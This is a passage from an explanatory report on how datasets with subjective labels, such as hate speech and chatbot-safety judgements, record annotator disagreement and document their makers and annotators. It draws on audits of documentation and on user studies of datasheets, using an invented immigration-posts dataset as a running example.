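Documentation needs to describe the aggregation rule in more detail than "majority vote", because the rule can change labels. Belay and colleagues describe AfriHate, a collection of hate speech data in African languages, in which some posts had four annotators. When the annotators split two against two, the team gave priority to the label "hate". That choice is defensible if a team would rather flag too much than too little, but someone using only the final labels might mistake those posts for clear cases.

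The label file should also record whether annotators saw a model's suggestions. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labelling, warns that when they do, higher consistency can mean either useful coordination or the loss of real disagreement. Bazaid and Zubiaga used a model to help choose comments but avoided this problem by never showing annotators its predictions.

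For prescriptive datasets, a rationale can simply name the guideline the annotator applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on, and proposes that they report it for every item. In the invented dataset, this would take much less time than writing an explanation, and it would show which part of the definition causes the most trouble.

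*Counting on Consensus* (2026) encourages researchers to report measures of how much labels vary as well as agreement scores. The curators could give kappa for the dataset and the vote counts for each post. With two labels and five annotators, also reporting entropy would add little, since users can calculate it from the counts.

### How DICES, PRISM and Community Alignment record divergence

Three large datasets of judgements about chatbots keep individual responses, but their designs allow users to study different kinds of disagreement.

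| Dataset | What people judged | People per item | Reasons recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Safety of chatbot conversations | 123 in one part, 60–70 in the other | Answers to 16 or 24 detailed questions |
| PRISM | Quality of answers in their own conversations | 1 | Ratings of specific qualities, and written feedback on each conversation |
| Community Alignment | Which of four answers they preferred | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Written explanations for 44% of comparisons |

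DICES (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*) is best for studying disagreement about the same item. In one part, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. In the other, a further 173 people in India and the United States rated 990 conversations between them. Both parts record an identifier and demographic details for each rater, and raters could answer "unsure".

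Under the published aggregation rule, a conversation is unsafe for a rater who answers "yes" to any of the detailed questions, which range from serious harm to brand promotion. A dataset user who doesn't consider brand endorsement a safety problem can leave out that question and recalculate the result.

Each of the 350 conversations also has a safety label from an expert, with the expert's reason. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of conversations. In most of these cases, the expert considered the conversation unsafe and the crowd considered it safe. The experts may have noticed dangers that the crowd missed, but they also belonged to the team that writes the rules for raters, so they may have applied stricter standards. If the dataset included only one of the two labels, users would not know that the expert and the crowd had disagreed.

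Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected more information about each person. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who described their values and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect". The instructions were descriptive and gave no guidelines about what makes an answer good. A pseudonymous identifier links every rating to the person's profile. *PRISM-X* (2026) has since used these profiles to study personalised models.

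PRISM is good evidence of what different people ask and like, but it can't show how two people would judge the same answer. Participants chose their own topics, so each prompt has ratings from only one person. If religious participants gave lower ratings than others, they might have had different standards or asked about subjects that chatbots handle badly.

The Community Alignment dataset, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), adds this overlap. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, about two thirds of them in languages other than English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, so users can learn more about each person's preferences.

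Zhang and colleagues also show that the answers people can choose from limit which disagreements a dataset can record. They asked 15,000 people in the same five countries to choose between answers written to express different values, and people's choices varied widely. But when the researchers gave the same requests to 21 language models, the English answers matched the values of only 41% of people. Sets of four answers from one model often included none that expressed traditional values, such as one offering religious comfort after a loss, so people who wanted such an answer could not have chosen it. For Community Alignment, the researchers therefore prompted a model to write varied answers.

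The invented dataset has the same kind of limit. A140 skipped the "enriched" post because the form had no option for "could be sarcasm", and other annotators with the same doubt may have picked a label anyway. Publishing all 25,000 labels won't recover answers the form didn't allow.

### Careless and hateful labels

*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026), a study of hate speech, treats every annotation as a valid expression of a person's perspective. Critics can fairly object that this gives a random click or a bigot's verdict the same standing as a considered judgement. Perspectivists don't have to treat every label as valid. Basile and colleagues expect some divergent labels to come from error, inattention or negligence, and consider separating these from real differences in view an open problem.

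The best policy for careless labels is to mark them and keep them in the release. Aroyo and colleagues judged 19 of the 123 raters in the smaller part of DICES unreliable, based on signs such as working very fast or giving the same answer for every conversation. They excluded these raters from their analysis but kept their labels in the published data, so anyone can check whether the exclusions affected a result.

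Excluding a single vote can change an item's final label when few people labelled it. A131 spent six seconds on the "enriched" post. Removing that vote would leave a two-two tie, and a rule like AfriHate's would then change the label from "not harmful" to "harmful". A single fast answer is weak evidence of carelessness, since a person may recognise a familiar phrase at once. Curators should therefore look for a pattern across many posts. They should also not treat disagreement with the majority as a sign of poor work, because that would remove the people whose labels they meant to keep.

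Hateful labels are harder to handle. Suppose that six of the 200 annotators mark every post "not harmful", including direct threats. They would account for 750 of the 25,000 labels, or 3%. A majority vote would usually override their labels, but also hide them. If the dataset keeps individual labels, a user can find the six annotators, read their rationales and exclude their labels.

Majority voting doesn't protect against a prejudice that is common. If 60% of annotators see nothing wrong with a slur, a majority in a group of five will label it "not harmful" about 68% of the time, and the published label will look like a neutral fact. Keeping the individual labels would at least show that many people objected.

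Curators can publish annotators' views without endorsing them, as pollsters do, but a model trained on the labels may act on those views. The solution is to decide which questions to leave to the annotators' judgement. For example, a forum that bans threats should write a prescriptive rule against them and apply it however the annotators vote. It can use the divergent labels for posts that its policy doesn't settle, like the "enriched" one. Curators can also withhold a rationale that abuses someone, mark the removal with a code, and still publish the label.

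A more practical objection comes from *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), which warns that the search for more perspectives creates a demand for ever more annotators. This raises concerns about their pay and treatment, favours well-funded researchers and increases the risks to privacy. These are good reasons for a small project not to recruit 123 people per post, but much weaker reasons not to keep labels that annotators have already given. The curators of the invented dataset have already paid for all 25,000 labels, so publishing them would take only the time needed to prepare the files and check that they don't expose anyone.

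## Checking documentation for completeness, and what audits find

A reviewer who opens the release of the invented dataset would find the instructions, the labels for 5,000 immigration posts, a decision log and a positionality statement. To judge whether this is adequate, the reviewer has to check what is missing and whether the rest is informative. Counting missing items is easier than judging how informative the others are, so most audits of documentation measure completeness. Researchers list the items they expect and check how many each dataset's makers reported.

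### What papers report about their annotators

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited research on natural language processing (NLP). They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from ACL venues for terms such as "annotator" and "crowdsourcing", which gave them 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025, containing 2,667 annotation tasks. They counted tasks because one paper may, for example, use students to build a dataset and crowdworkers to test a model, but describe only one group.

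A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each paper and filled in 26 categories. To check it, the researchers coded 72 tasks from 41 papers by hand and settled their disagreements. The model matched the settled answers 80% of the time, about as often as two people had matched each other (79%). Agreement varied widely by category, at 97% for whether a paper gave the annotators' ages but only 59% for how the annotators were recruited.

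Papers usually included basic facts about the work, such as the source of the annotators (90% of tasks) and the number of items (86%). They were much less likely to provide the instructions (34%) or to report the annotators' proficiency in the language (24%) or any training (19%). By the audit's before-and-after counts, about 5% of tasks came with the annotators' ages, 6% with their gender and 0.6% with their political orientation. The makers kept disagreement as a spread of labels in only 14 of the 2,667 tasks.

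The audit's high figure for reporting annotators' expertise, 86.5% of tasks, is misleading because it includes tasks that the model classified as needing no special knowledge, whatever the paper said. Without them, papers described the annotators' expertise for about 47% of tasks. The search may also have favoured papers that emphasise their annotation, so Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that their rates may be too high for the field as a whole.

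Labels for hate speech, stance, humour and similar subjects depend most on who the annotators are. Papers on these subjects mentioned demographics and language background somewhat more often than other papers, but their reporting was no more complete overall. The purpose of the labels made a bigger difference. Researchers building a dataset reported considerably more than those asking people to rate a model's output, and the gap lasted throughout the period.

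### The Reportage Score of the invented dataset

To compare tasks, Kunilovskaya and colleagues calculate a Reportage Score:

Reportage Score = applicable items reported / applicable items

Ten items apply to every task, including the instructions, recruitment, training and pay. Five more apply to subjective tasks: age, gender, country of residence, country of origin and political orientation. Whether another six apply depends on the design. For example, inter-annotator agreement doesn't apply if each data point had only one annotator.

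For the invented dataset, 20 items apply. The only one that drops out is the number of posts per annotator, because readers can work it out from the other numbers. Suppose that the curators report these 14:

- the instructions, recruitment, applicant screening and pay;
- the number of annotators, of posts and of labels per post;
- the agreement measure and its value, the majority vote, and the rule for excluding annotators;
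- the annotators' ages and country of residence, and their expertise, which seems to count automatically because the task needs none.

They leave out training, language proficiency, education, gender, country of origin and political orientation. The score is 14/20, or 0.70. (The paper's appendix can be read as excluding the majority vote for a task like this, which would make it 13/19, or 0.68.)

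Suppose the curators delete four facts from their documentation: that none of them has applied for a visa, that a forum company paid for the work, that curator D voted against the definition of "harmful", and that a filter removed 1,140 posts. The score stays at 0.70. If they then add totals for the annotators' gender and education, it rises to 0.80, although users now know less about why the labels came out as they did. Reporting how many annotators have applied for a visa would not raise the score either, because the only related items it covers are countries of residence and origin.

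The score can also pressure curators to collect sensitive information. Kunilovskaya and colleagues say that nobody should collect personal data when doing so is unnecessary or unsafe, but a curator who leaves out political orientation for that reason loses the same credit as one who forgot it. Reviewers should count an omission as an answer when the curator gives a reason for it.

### Did checklists raise reporting?

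The ACL conferences introduced their responsible-research checklist in 2022, midway through the audit period. Average scores had been rising since 2018. Kunilovskaya and colleagues fitted a line to the scores from before 2022 and extended it to compare with later scores. Scores rose a little in 2022 and then grew more slowly than before. The researchers found no evidence that the checklist produced a substantial immediate improvement.

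This doesn't show that the checklist failed, because there was no control group of similar papers whose authors never saw it. Extending the earlier trend line assumes that reporting would have kept improving at the same pace. If it was about to level off anyway, the checklist may have helped to sustain it. Four years is also a short period to project a trend from, and authors may have changed their habits early, since NeurIPS had introduced a similar checklist in 2021. The researchers ruled out one explanation, the growing share of papers in which people rate a model's output, because reporting levelled off at about the same time in those papers and in papers that built datasets.

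The audit's counts for individual items allow another rough test. If the checklist had an effect, the items it covers should have improved more than the others.

| Item | Covered by the checklist? | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions available | Yes | 20% | 40% |
| Whether annotators were paid | Yes | 37% | 63% |
| Gender | Yes | 1% | 8% |
| Country of residence | Yes | 12% | 15% |
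| Number of annotators | No | 49% | 68% |
| Training | No | 13% | 21% |
| How disagreements were settled | No | 23% | 24% |
| Labels per item | No | 69% | 63% |

The large gains in reporting of instructions and pay are consistent with the checklist having an effect. But reporting of the number of annotators rose almost as much without a checklist question, and reporting of country of residence barely changed even though the checklist asks about it. The checklist probably helped with some items, but these figures can't show by how much.

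Comparisons between venues have a similar weakness. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) used a language model to compare 4,041 papers from two general data journals with 232 dataset papers from NeurIPS, which encouraged authors to use documentation templates. NeurIPS authors were far more likely to discuss the limits of their data (65% against 8%) and, where relevant, social concerns (58% against 12%). However, only 2.2% of NeurIPS papers with annotated data profiled the annotators, compared with 3.6% in the journals. The two groups of authors work in different fields, so the templates may not explain why NeurIPS papers did better on limits and social concerns. But encouraging authors to use templates was clearly not enough to get them to describe their annotators.

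Authors comply when a requirement is simple and easy to check. In 2025, the first year NeurIPS required a Croissant file, 426 of the 497 papers accepted to the datasets track had one that could be retrieved, according to *Croissant Baker* (2026). Nearly all the exceptions were papers with no public address for a dataset; of the 425 papers with an address, 423 had the file. These counts don't measure whether authors filled in the optional fields about annotators.

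A conference could get better evidence by adding a new question for a random half of its submissions. Comparing the published papers could then show whether the question changed what authors reported, and whether they answered in any detail.

### What users find on the download page

In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked only the pages where users get the data, because many people download a dataset without reading the paper about it. They took 25 popular datasets from each of Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine repository. They first presented the work in 2023, so some of the pages have probably changed.

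Very few of the 100 pages contained more than half of the expected information. Most described the data (92%) and earlier uses of it (95%). Only 11 had any information about the people who cleaned or labelled the data, and two mentioned other ways the makers could have done this. None analysed how the dataset might affect the people it describes.

All 11 pages with information about those workers were on Hugging Face, whose documentation form has tags for it. Rondina and colleagues conclude that repositories can do a lot to improve documentation through the fields they provide. But a page counted as having this information even if it only had a tag. "Crowdsourced" is more useful than a blank, but a user of the invented dataset would still not know that the platform required a US bank account.

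### Good documentation for a collection can hide a weak part

Documentation can be complete and accurate for a whole dataset but misleading about the part a user needs. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, examined 21 resources that developers use to make models safer or to test them. They assessed the Hausa, Swahili and French parts separately, 25 in all. Only six had their own figure for inter-annotator agreement.

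XTREMESPEECH, a hate speech dataset annotated by local fact-checkers, has a full data statement, but its makers reported annotator agreement of only 0.13 for the Kenyan part. Onuoha and colleagues think the categories, designed for comparing several countries, didn't match distinctions that people in Kenya make. A reviewer who only checked for a data statement would have passed the dataset without noticing the low agreement.

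UbuntuGuard, a set of safety tests in African languages, used machine translation for its policy documents and set a minimum quality score of 70. It released both the Swahili documents, which scored 93, and the Hausa documents, which scored 66. TukaBench, another set of tests, described 986 Hausa items but had released 300. A reviewer can find that kind of gap only by opening the files and counting the items.

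A single auditor assessed each part, and the researchers didn't measure how closely a second auditor would have agreed. They acknowledge that this is one of the faults they look for. The counts and published scores are more reliable than their ratings of how severe each gap was.

The same problem affects demographic fields. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) audited six general English speech datasets and two made with queer communities. All eight recorded how speakers described their own gender, so all would pass a check for a self-reported gender field. Yet in the six general datasets, speakers recorded as transgender, non-binary or otherwise outside the categories of cisgender man and woman made up at most 1.4% of the total.

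Common Voice, the largest of the six, offered "transgender" and "non-binary" as options, but none of its 94,911 speakers had chosen either. Fairspeech left out its non-binary participants because there were too few of them, to avoid skewing the results. Neither dataset can be used to test whether a speech system works for non-binary people. Documentation should give the number of people in each category, including the zeros, and list any group that was removed. For very small groups, a figure such as "fewer than five" protects privacy better than an exact count.

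Sheppard and colleagues found a public mention of ethical review for only three of the eight datasets. They point out that companies may have held internal reviews without publishing them. Reviewers checking documentation should be similarly careful, because a missing entry shows only that the makers didn't report the information.

### Rubrics that include reflexivity

A rubric sets out what an answer must contain to earn each rating, so reviewers can judge the content of an answer as well as whether one was given. *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) presents a rubric with 19 elements that draws on the work of archivists and data librarians. Each element has a minimum standard, which documentation passes or fails, and a standard of excellence, which it meets fully, partly or not at all.

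Unlike most completeness scores, the rubric has a group of elements on ethics and reflexivity. Under "context awareness", dataset makers should consider how their own perspectives, their field's assumptions, and social, political and historical conditions affected the dataset. Another element covers how their expertise and working habits shaped it. The strong positionality statement for the invented dataset would help with both. The published description doesn't list recorded dissent as a separate element.

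The researchers tried the rubric on 25 randomly chosen datasets from the NeurIPS datasets track. Six had no datasheet or similar document. Among the other 19, some makers had altered a standard template in ways that left out important details, and some gave ambiguous or unverifiable answers.

Raters also found the rubric hard to apply consistently. Two raters failed one dataset's makers on expertise for not discussing the skills the work required, while a third passed them because the documentation described the subject as highly specialised. Disagreement fell from 32% of ratings in the training round to 7% in the last round, but Bhardwaj and colleagues can't tell how much of the drop came from improving the rubric and how much from practice. In the final evaluations, raters also revised their ratings after reading one another's comments, so new reviewers would probably disagree more.

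The researchers suggest using such disagreements to start a discussion instead of always forcing a single rating. That is sensible for reflexivity, where two reviewers may reasonably expect different amounts of detail. A conference that rejects papers over documentation would still need to tell authors the minimum requirements in advance.

Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, also prefer rubrics to yes-or-no checklists, which they say can become a formality that authors satisfy with vague answers. Their rubric has ten dimensions, including annotators' expertise and demographics, but none covers the curators' position or dissent. Its best feature is that raters must explain each rating and cite the passage that supports it.

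Even so, rating was difficult. Experts rated 100 NeurIPS submissions and other experts checked the ratings. The researchers then re-examined 100 of the individual judgements with a language model's help and found that 26% were still wrong, often because people had missed a detail. They want models to assist reviewers. A model could find the relevant passages, but someone who knows the subject should judge whether "our team was diverse" explains anything.

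### Checks for content, with passing and failing answers

The following checks are for the invented dataset, but most would suit any dataset with subjective labels. Every failing answer in the table would still count as a filled field in a completeness check.

| Check | Failing answer | Passing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do the curators connect their position to a decision? | "Our backgrounds may have affected how we collected posts." | "We chose the search terms ourselves. None of us uses Spanish-language forums, so we probably missed terms that are common there." |
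| Do they say who was absent? | "Our annotators came from a wide range of backgrounds." | "Thirty of the 200 annotators were immigrants. None had been through the asylum system." |
| Can users see where annotators disagreed? | "We resolved all disagreements." | "On 1,310 posts the vote was three to two. The label file has all five votes." |
| Do they report results for the difficult part of the data? | "Kappa was 0.58." | "Kappa was 0.58 overall and 0.21 on posts without an insult or a threat." |
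| Do they record dissent among themselves? | "The team agreed on the final definition." | "We adopted the definition by three votes to one. Entry 14 of the log gives curator D's objection." |
| Do they explain what they left out? | "Political views: N/A." | "We didn't ask about political views, because annotators feared that their employers might find out." |
| Does the release match the description? | "All labels are available," with a file of 5,000 majority labels | "The file has 25,640 rows, for 25,000 labels and 640 skipped posts." |

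A reviewer can test a doubtful answer by asking whether it would fit another dataset's documentation equally well. The failing answer about backgrounds would also fit a dataset about football, while the sentence about Spanish-language forums would make sense only for this dataset. A user could also act on that sentence by searching those forums for missing terms.

If the check on dissent rewarded objections, it would encourage people to invent them. When the curators report no dissent, the reviewer can instead ask who was able to object and how. An answer such as "The four of us agreed, and nobody asked the annotators" would pass, because it is specific and discloses a weakness.

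An answer can pass a completeness check and still be false. A reviewer can compare the number of rows in the label file with the stated number and recalculate kappa, but usually can't verify what happened in a meeting. It makes sense to start with the claims that can be checked against the files. If the curators say they released every label but the file contains only majority votes, their account of how they reached the definition also deserves closer questioning.

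The reviewer should then adjust the remaining checks to the task. A reviewer shouldn't reject a dataset of car counts for lacking a positionality statement. For the invented dataset, a reviewer could accept missing figures on education but should send the documentation back if the curators don't say who defined "harmful".

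## Does documentation change how datasets are used?

Documentation can pass every check for completeness and content without making any difference to how people use the dataset. They might never open it, or might read it and carry on as planned. For documentation to help the people whom a model affects, several things have to happen in turn. Suppose that a company wants to use the invented dataset of immigration posts to moderate a forum for recent immigrants:

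1. An engineer at the company opens the documentation.
2. The engineer notices a problem, such as the recruitment platform's bank account rule, which probably kept out many recent immigrants.
3. The company changes a decision, for example by paying for extra labels from recent immigrants.
4. The finished filter behaves differently because of those labels.
5. The forum's users are better off.

If each step succeeded 70% of the time once the earlier ones had, documentation would help in only about 17% of cases. Most of the evidence is about the early steps, such as whether engineers notice a problem, and doesn't show that their models improved.

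Documentation can also have an effect before any user reads it, if writing it leads curators to change the dataset.

### Popular datasets have fuller documentation

Users often have little documentation to read. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found annotation instructions for only about a third of the tasks they audited. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) analysed "dataset cards", the descriptions that makers publish on a dataset's download page on Hugging Face. In March 2023, 7,433 of the site's 24,065 datasets had a card with any text on it.

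Those 7,433 datasets received 95.0% of all downloads, so a dataset with a card had, on average, more than 40 times as many downloads as one without. Among datasets with cards, 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded had all five sections that the site's community recommends filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads.

Good documentation may attract users, but popularity could also lead to documentation. When thousands of people use a dataset, some ask questions, which gives the makers a reason to write down the answers. Well-known laboratories may also produce both popular datasets and thorough cards because they have more staff. Only 82 datasets accounted for 80% of downloads, so they dominate the figures. Yang and colleagues describe the link between documentation and popularity as a correlation, and suggest that future studies consider each dataset's creation date and field.

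They also trained a language model to predict a dataset's downloads from the text of its card, then deleted the section on how to use the dataset from cards that had one. The predicted downloads fell by 1.85%, which they take as evidence that such sections make datasets more popular. But the deletion changed only the predicted downloads, not the actual ones. If popular datasets tend to have these sections, the model will predict fewer downloads when the section is missing, whether or not it ever attracted users.

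Downloads are a poor measure of documentation's success, because honest documentation should discourage some people from using the dataset. If the forum company reads about the bank account rule and chooses a different dataset, the documentation has succeeded, but the dataset gets one fewer download.

The study is more informative about what a reader would find. In the 100 most popular cards, only 2.1% of the text covered considerations for using the data (social impact, bias and limitations), while about 70% described the dataset and its structure. Most of those cards had all five sections, so the section on considerations was usually short rather than missing. Five people also rated 150 randomly chosen cards, and the cards' guidance on use scored an average of 1.14 out of 5. An engineer could read many of these cards in full without learning of a problem with the dataset.

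### A randomised study of datasheets

The best evidence on whether people open documentation and notice problems comes from Boyd's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*. Boyd tested the datasheet template by Gebru and colleagues on 23 machine-learning engineers, eight of them students. Each engineer worked at their own computer and thought aloud for about 25 minutes.

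The engineers had to plan a system for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, then recognise repeat offenders and predict suspicious behaviour. Boyd gave them all a sample of 171 photographs, which she had chosen so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white. She also gave a datasheet to 11 of the engineers, picked at random.

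Ten of the 11 opened it without encouragement. Three of them exclaimed at its length and turned to something else, but all came back to it when they had questions about the data. Boyd had worried that she would have to rebalance the groups because too few people would read it.

After the task, she interviewed the engineers, starting with general questions about their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues. The table shows when each engineer first raised an ethical issue.

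| First mention of an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet (64%) raised an issue unprompted, compared with 4 of the 12 without one (33%). A two-sided Fisher's exact test, calculated here from Boyd's counts, gives p ≈ 0.22. If datasheets made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 22% of the time. The result is encouraging but weak evidence. A study would need roughly 40 to 45 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large.

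Of the seven engineers with datasheets who raised an issue, four first did so while reading the datasheet. The other three were looking at the photographs or the task description, as were all four in the group without datasheets. We would expect this pattern if the datasheet caused the extra noticing. The only engineer who never raised an issue was also the only one who did not open the datasheet.

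However, the datasheet named two of the issues. It acknowledged that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people in them might not have agreed to their publication. It didn't mention other problems Boyd had built into the task, such as shoppers' privacy or treating people as suspects before they have done anything. The study therefore partly tests whether engineers repeat a warning they have just read. That is useful to know, but the study is weaker evidence that documentation helps people find problems its makers missed.

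Some engineers did go beyond the warnings. About half of the issues they raised while reading the datasheet came up during technical passages. One engineer began to worry about racial bias after reading that the makers had sampled the photographs at random. Another joked through much of the document about not caring, then reached a question about whether anyone had analysed how the dataset might affect the people in it. The answer was no, and the engineer said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." A template that requires curators to disclose what they haven't done can evidently prompt a reader to think about it.

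Boyd could count only what people said, so engineers without a datasheet may have seen that the faces were mostly white but not mentioned it because they thought it irrelevant to the task. A datasheet signals that such things matter, and she argues that it would still be useful if it sent the same signal at work. She also coded the recordings herself and could see who had a datasheet. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when engineers in both groups may have been unusually alert to race and policing. According to the dissertation's abstract, engineers with datasheets noticed issues earlier, but Boyd found that recognition happened too gradually to time with confidence.

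By the end of the interview, everyone without a datasheet had named at least one issue, five of them only when asked directly. Asking engineers about ethics may therefore achieve some of what a datasheet does, with less work. Boyd suggests asking from time to time, because people could start answering "no" to a routine question out of habit. But engineers can only report what they already know or can see in the data. For example, nobody at the forum company could guess from the posts and labels that annotators had needed a US bank account.

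### From noticing a problem to changing a decision

Boyd also recorded what the engineers proposed to do. Four suggested replacing the dataset, and all four had a datasheet. By the same test, chance alone would produce such a lopsided split only about 4% of the time. But the engineers proposed more than ten different remedies, so one or two were likely to split unevenly by chance. For example, four of the six who wanted to keep a person involved in the system's decisions had no datasheet. The one engineer who considered stopping the project also had no datasheet. The engineers made these plans in an exercise, with no employer or deadline to discourage them.

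Engineers who noticed the same problem often disagreed about the solution. Many wanted to change the mix of people in the photographs, but they had five different targets, including the shops' customers, the US population and equal numbers from each group. One considered matching the population of criminals. Two thought of darkening the skin of white people in the photographs, but one dropped the idea because facial features differ too. So when the curators of the invented dataset tell users that it is skewed, they should also suggest a remedy, such as collecting labels from recent immigrants before using the data to moderate their posts.

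People who write documentation may not see why its questions matter. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company before and after they answered the datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with. The practitioners found documentation useful for things like finding datasets and understanding unfamiliar ones. But they gave higher priority to whether a dataset was approved for use than to whether they or others should use it.

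They also didn't connect the questions with responsible AI, although the questions cover consent, privacy and the representation of demographic groups. They found it hard to judge what someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need to know. When they didn't know an answer, they typically didn't ask anyone for help.

Heger and colleagues say their study does not evaluate datasheets. They put all the questions in one Word document and left out the guidance on when to answer each. The findings still matter for positionality. A practitioner documenting the invented dataset could correctly name the forum company as its funder without mentioning that the funding explains the missing "can't tell" option. The researchers recommend guidance on how a dataset's characteristics could cause harm, along with more explicit prompts to reflect.

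Documentation can be too patchy to help users who want to act on it. Reid and Williams (2023), in *Right the Docs*, interviewed 13 people who worked with voice recordings or similar data, and examined the documents for nine voice datasets. The descriptions were fragmented, often failed to meet users' needs and were hard to compare. One interviewee, who needed a balance of male and female speakers, sometimes had to search through the recordings to find out who was speaking.

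Reid and Williams stress that documentation can't reduce bias unless somebody acts on it, for example by gathering more varied data. They also say that Boyd directly connects datasheets with improved practice. That claim is too strong, since she observed what engineers said during a short exercise and not how they later built anything.

### How readers react to a personal disclosure

Positionality statements may affect whether readers trust a dataset as well as what they notice in it. De Sousa and colleagues point out that readers' impressions of an author's position can influence how they receive the work. The closest experimental evidence is about researchers with a personal stake in their subject.

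In *When research is me-search*, Altenmüller, Lange and Gollwitzer (2021) report two experiments with members of the German public. In one, 314 people read a short proposal by a "Dr. Lohr" to study how people react to queer employees at work. Half read that Dr. Lohr identified as homosexual and was personally affected by the research, and the rest read that neither was true. Readers trusted the affected researcher slightly more, averaging 4.92 against 4.66 on a six-point scale.

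The effect depended on readers' existing attitudes to LGBTQ issues. Those with the most favourable attitudes trusted the affected researcher more and expected the findings to be more credible, while those with less favourable attitudes expected the findings to be less credible.

The other experiment, with 307 people and a proposal about perceptions of vegans, had a similar result. Disclosure had no overall effect on trust, because people who liked veganism trusted a vegan researcher more and people who disliked it trusted one less. After reading about a vegan researcher, critics of veganism also thought less of the whole field of research on it.

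Readers had no results to judge, and the disclosure contained no information about the quality of the methods. They seem to have interpreted it to suit their existing views. The effects were modest, with the combination of disclosure and attitude explaining 3% to 7% of the variation in ratings. But they support critics such as Savolainen and his co-authors, who fear that positionality statements encourage people to judge work by who did it. People who read that the curators of the invented dataset "all favour more open immigration rules" might trust the labels more if they agree, but might come to doubt every dataset about immigration if they disagree.

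The experiments don't show that the curators should have kept quiet. Altenmüller and colleagues compared researchers who said they were affected with researchers who said they weren't, but didn't include a proposal that left the matter out. Readers might have trusted a silent researcher more than either, or less. The disclosure was also a single sentence about identity, much like the weak invented statement. In the strong statement, the curators also report a check by a colleague with opposite views, which might reassure a sceptical reader, but the experiments didn't test anything similar.

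As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have attached a positionality statement to a dataset and measured what people then did with the data. Poole and Todd-Diaz (2026), who surveyed 62 archivists for *In the end, people are people*, note that there is also little empirical evidence about how archivists use positionality statements, even though the idea has become prominent in their profession.

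A trial would need at least three versions of the documentation. With the invented dataset, one group of engineers could get a datasheet alone, a second could get a datasheet with an account of the curators' decisions, and a third could get all of that plus the curators' views and experience. Critics who think transparency about methods is enough would expect no useful difference between the second and third groups. They would be wrong if engineers in the third group were more likely than those in the second to check posts about visa interviews, where the curators lacked experience.

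### Telling users who labelled the data

Other experiments have tested how the public reacts to information about labels. In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) showed 430 people a prototype that supposedly recognised emotions in faces. Some participants saw a sample of accurately labelled training images, while others saw a sample with mistakes, such as happy faces labelled "sad". They also varied who had labelled the images (a crowdworker or the participant) and whether the system showed racial bias.

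Accurate labels made the training data seem more credible, and people who considered it credible trusted the system more. This didn't hold when the system showed bias. According to Penn State's Institute for Computational and Data Sciences, people trusted the system less when they thought its performance was biased, but they were no less inclined to use it in future.

Readers of the invented dataset could not check the label on the "culturally enriched" post as easily as these participants could see that a smiling face was not sad.

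*Communicating and combating algorithmic bias*, a 2024 study of 597 people, is closer to the question of who the annotators were. It tested the effect of showing users that the training data, or the people who labelled it, were racially diverse. As an Elon University page explains, the researchers combined these cues with a system that either was or wasn't racially biased. Both cues encouraged people to use a mental shortcut and assume that something that looks representative is fair. They then expected the system to be fairer and trusted it more.

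The shortcut could easily mislead people. Suppose the forum company truthfully tells its users that 30 of the 200 annotators were immigrants. This would make users trust the filter more, even if the company trained it on the majority labels, which often don't reflect the immigrants' judgement.

Information about who is missing from a dataset seems to work less well as a warning. In three experiments with 769 people, *Racial bias in AI training data* found that participants generally did not see unrepresentative training data as a sign of bias, and judged the system by its performance instead. Participants' race also mattered, with Black participants perceiving more bias when all the unhappy faces in the training data were of Black people.

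Chen and Sundar cite more positive evidence from Anik and Bunt, who found that information about the people in training data helped users identify bias. The way a system presents the information may partly explain why the results differ. For example, a company could tell users, "This filter may miss threats that recent immigrants would recognise," instead of relying on them to work out what a percentage implies.

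### What researchers build from individual labels

Releasing annotator-level labels is the clearest case of a documentation choice affecting later models. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined eight existing datasets into TID-8. TID-8 includes the sentiment and emotion datasets in which Prabhakaran and colleagues found many annotators who rarely agreed with the majority.

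Each training example in TID-8 contains a text, an annotator's identifier and the label that person gave. The model learns a list of numbers for each annotator, called an embedding, which adjusts its predictions towards that person's habits. Another embedding summarises the labels that person gave to other texts. Using one or both improved predictions of individual labels on six of the eight datasets. For one model, accuracy on the emotion labels rose from 63% with the text alone to 70% with annotator embeddings. On a hate speech dataset with 819 annotators, the same model's accuracy rose from 75% to 77% at most.

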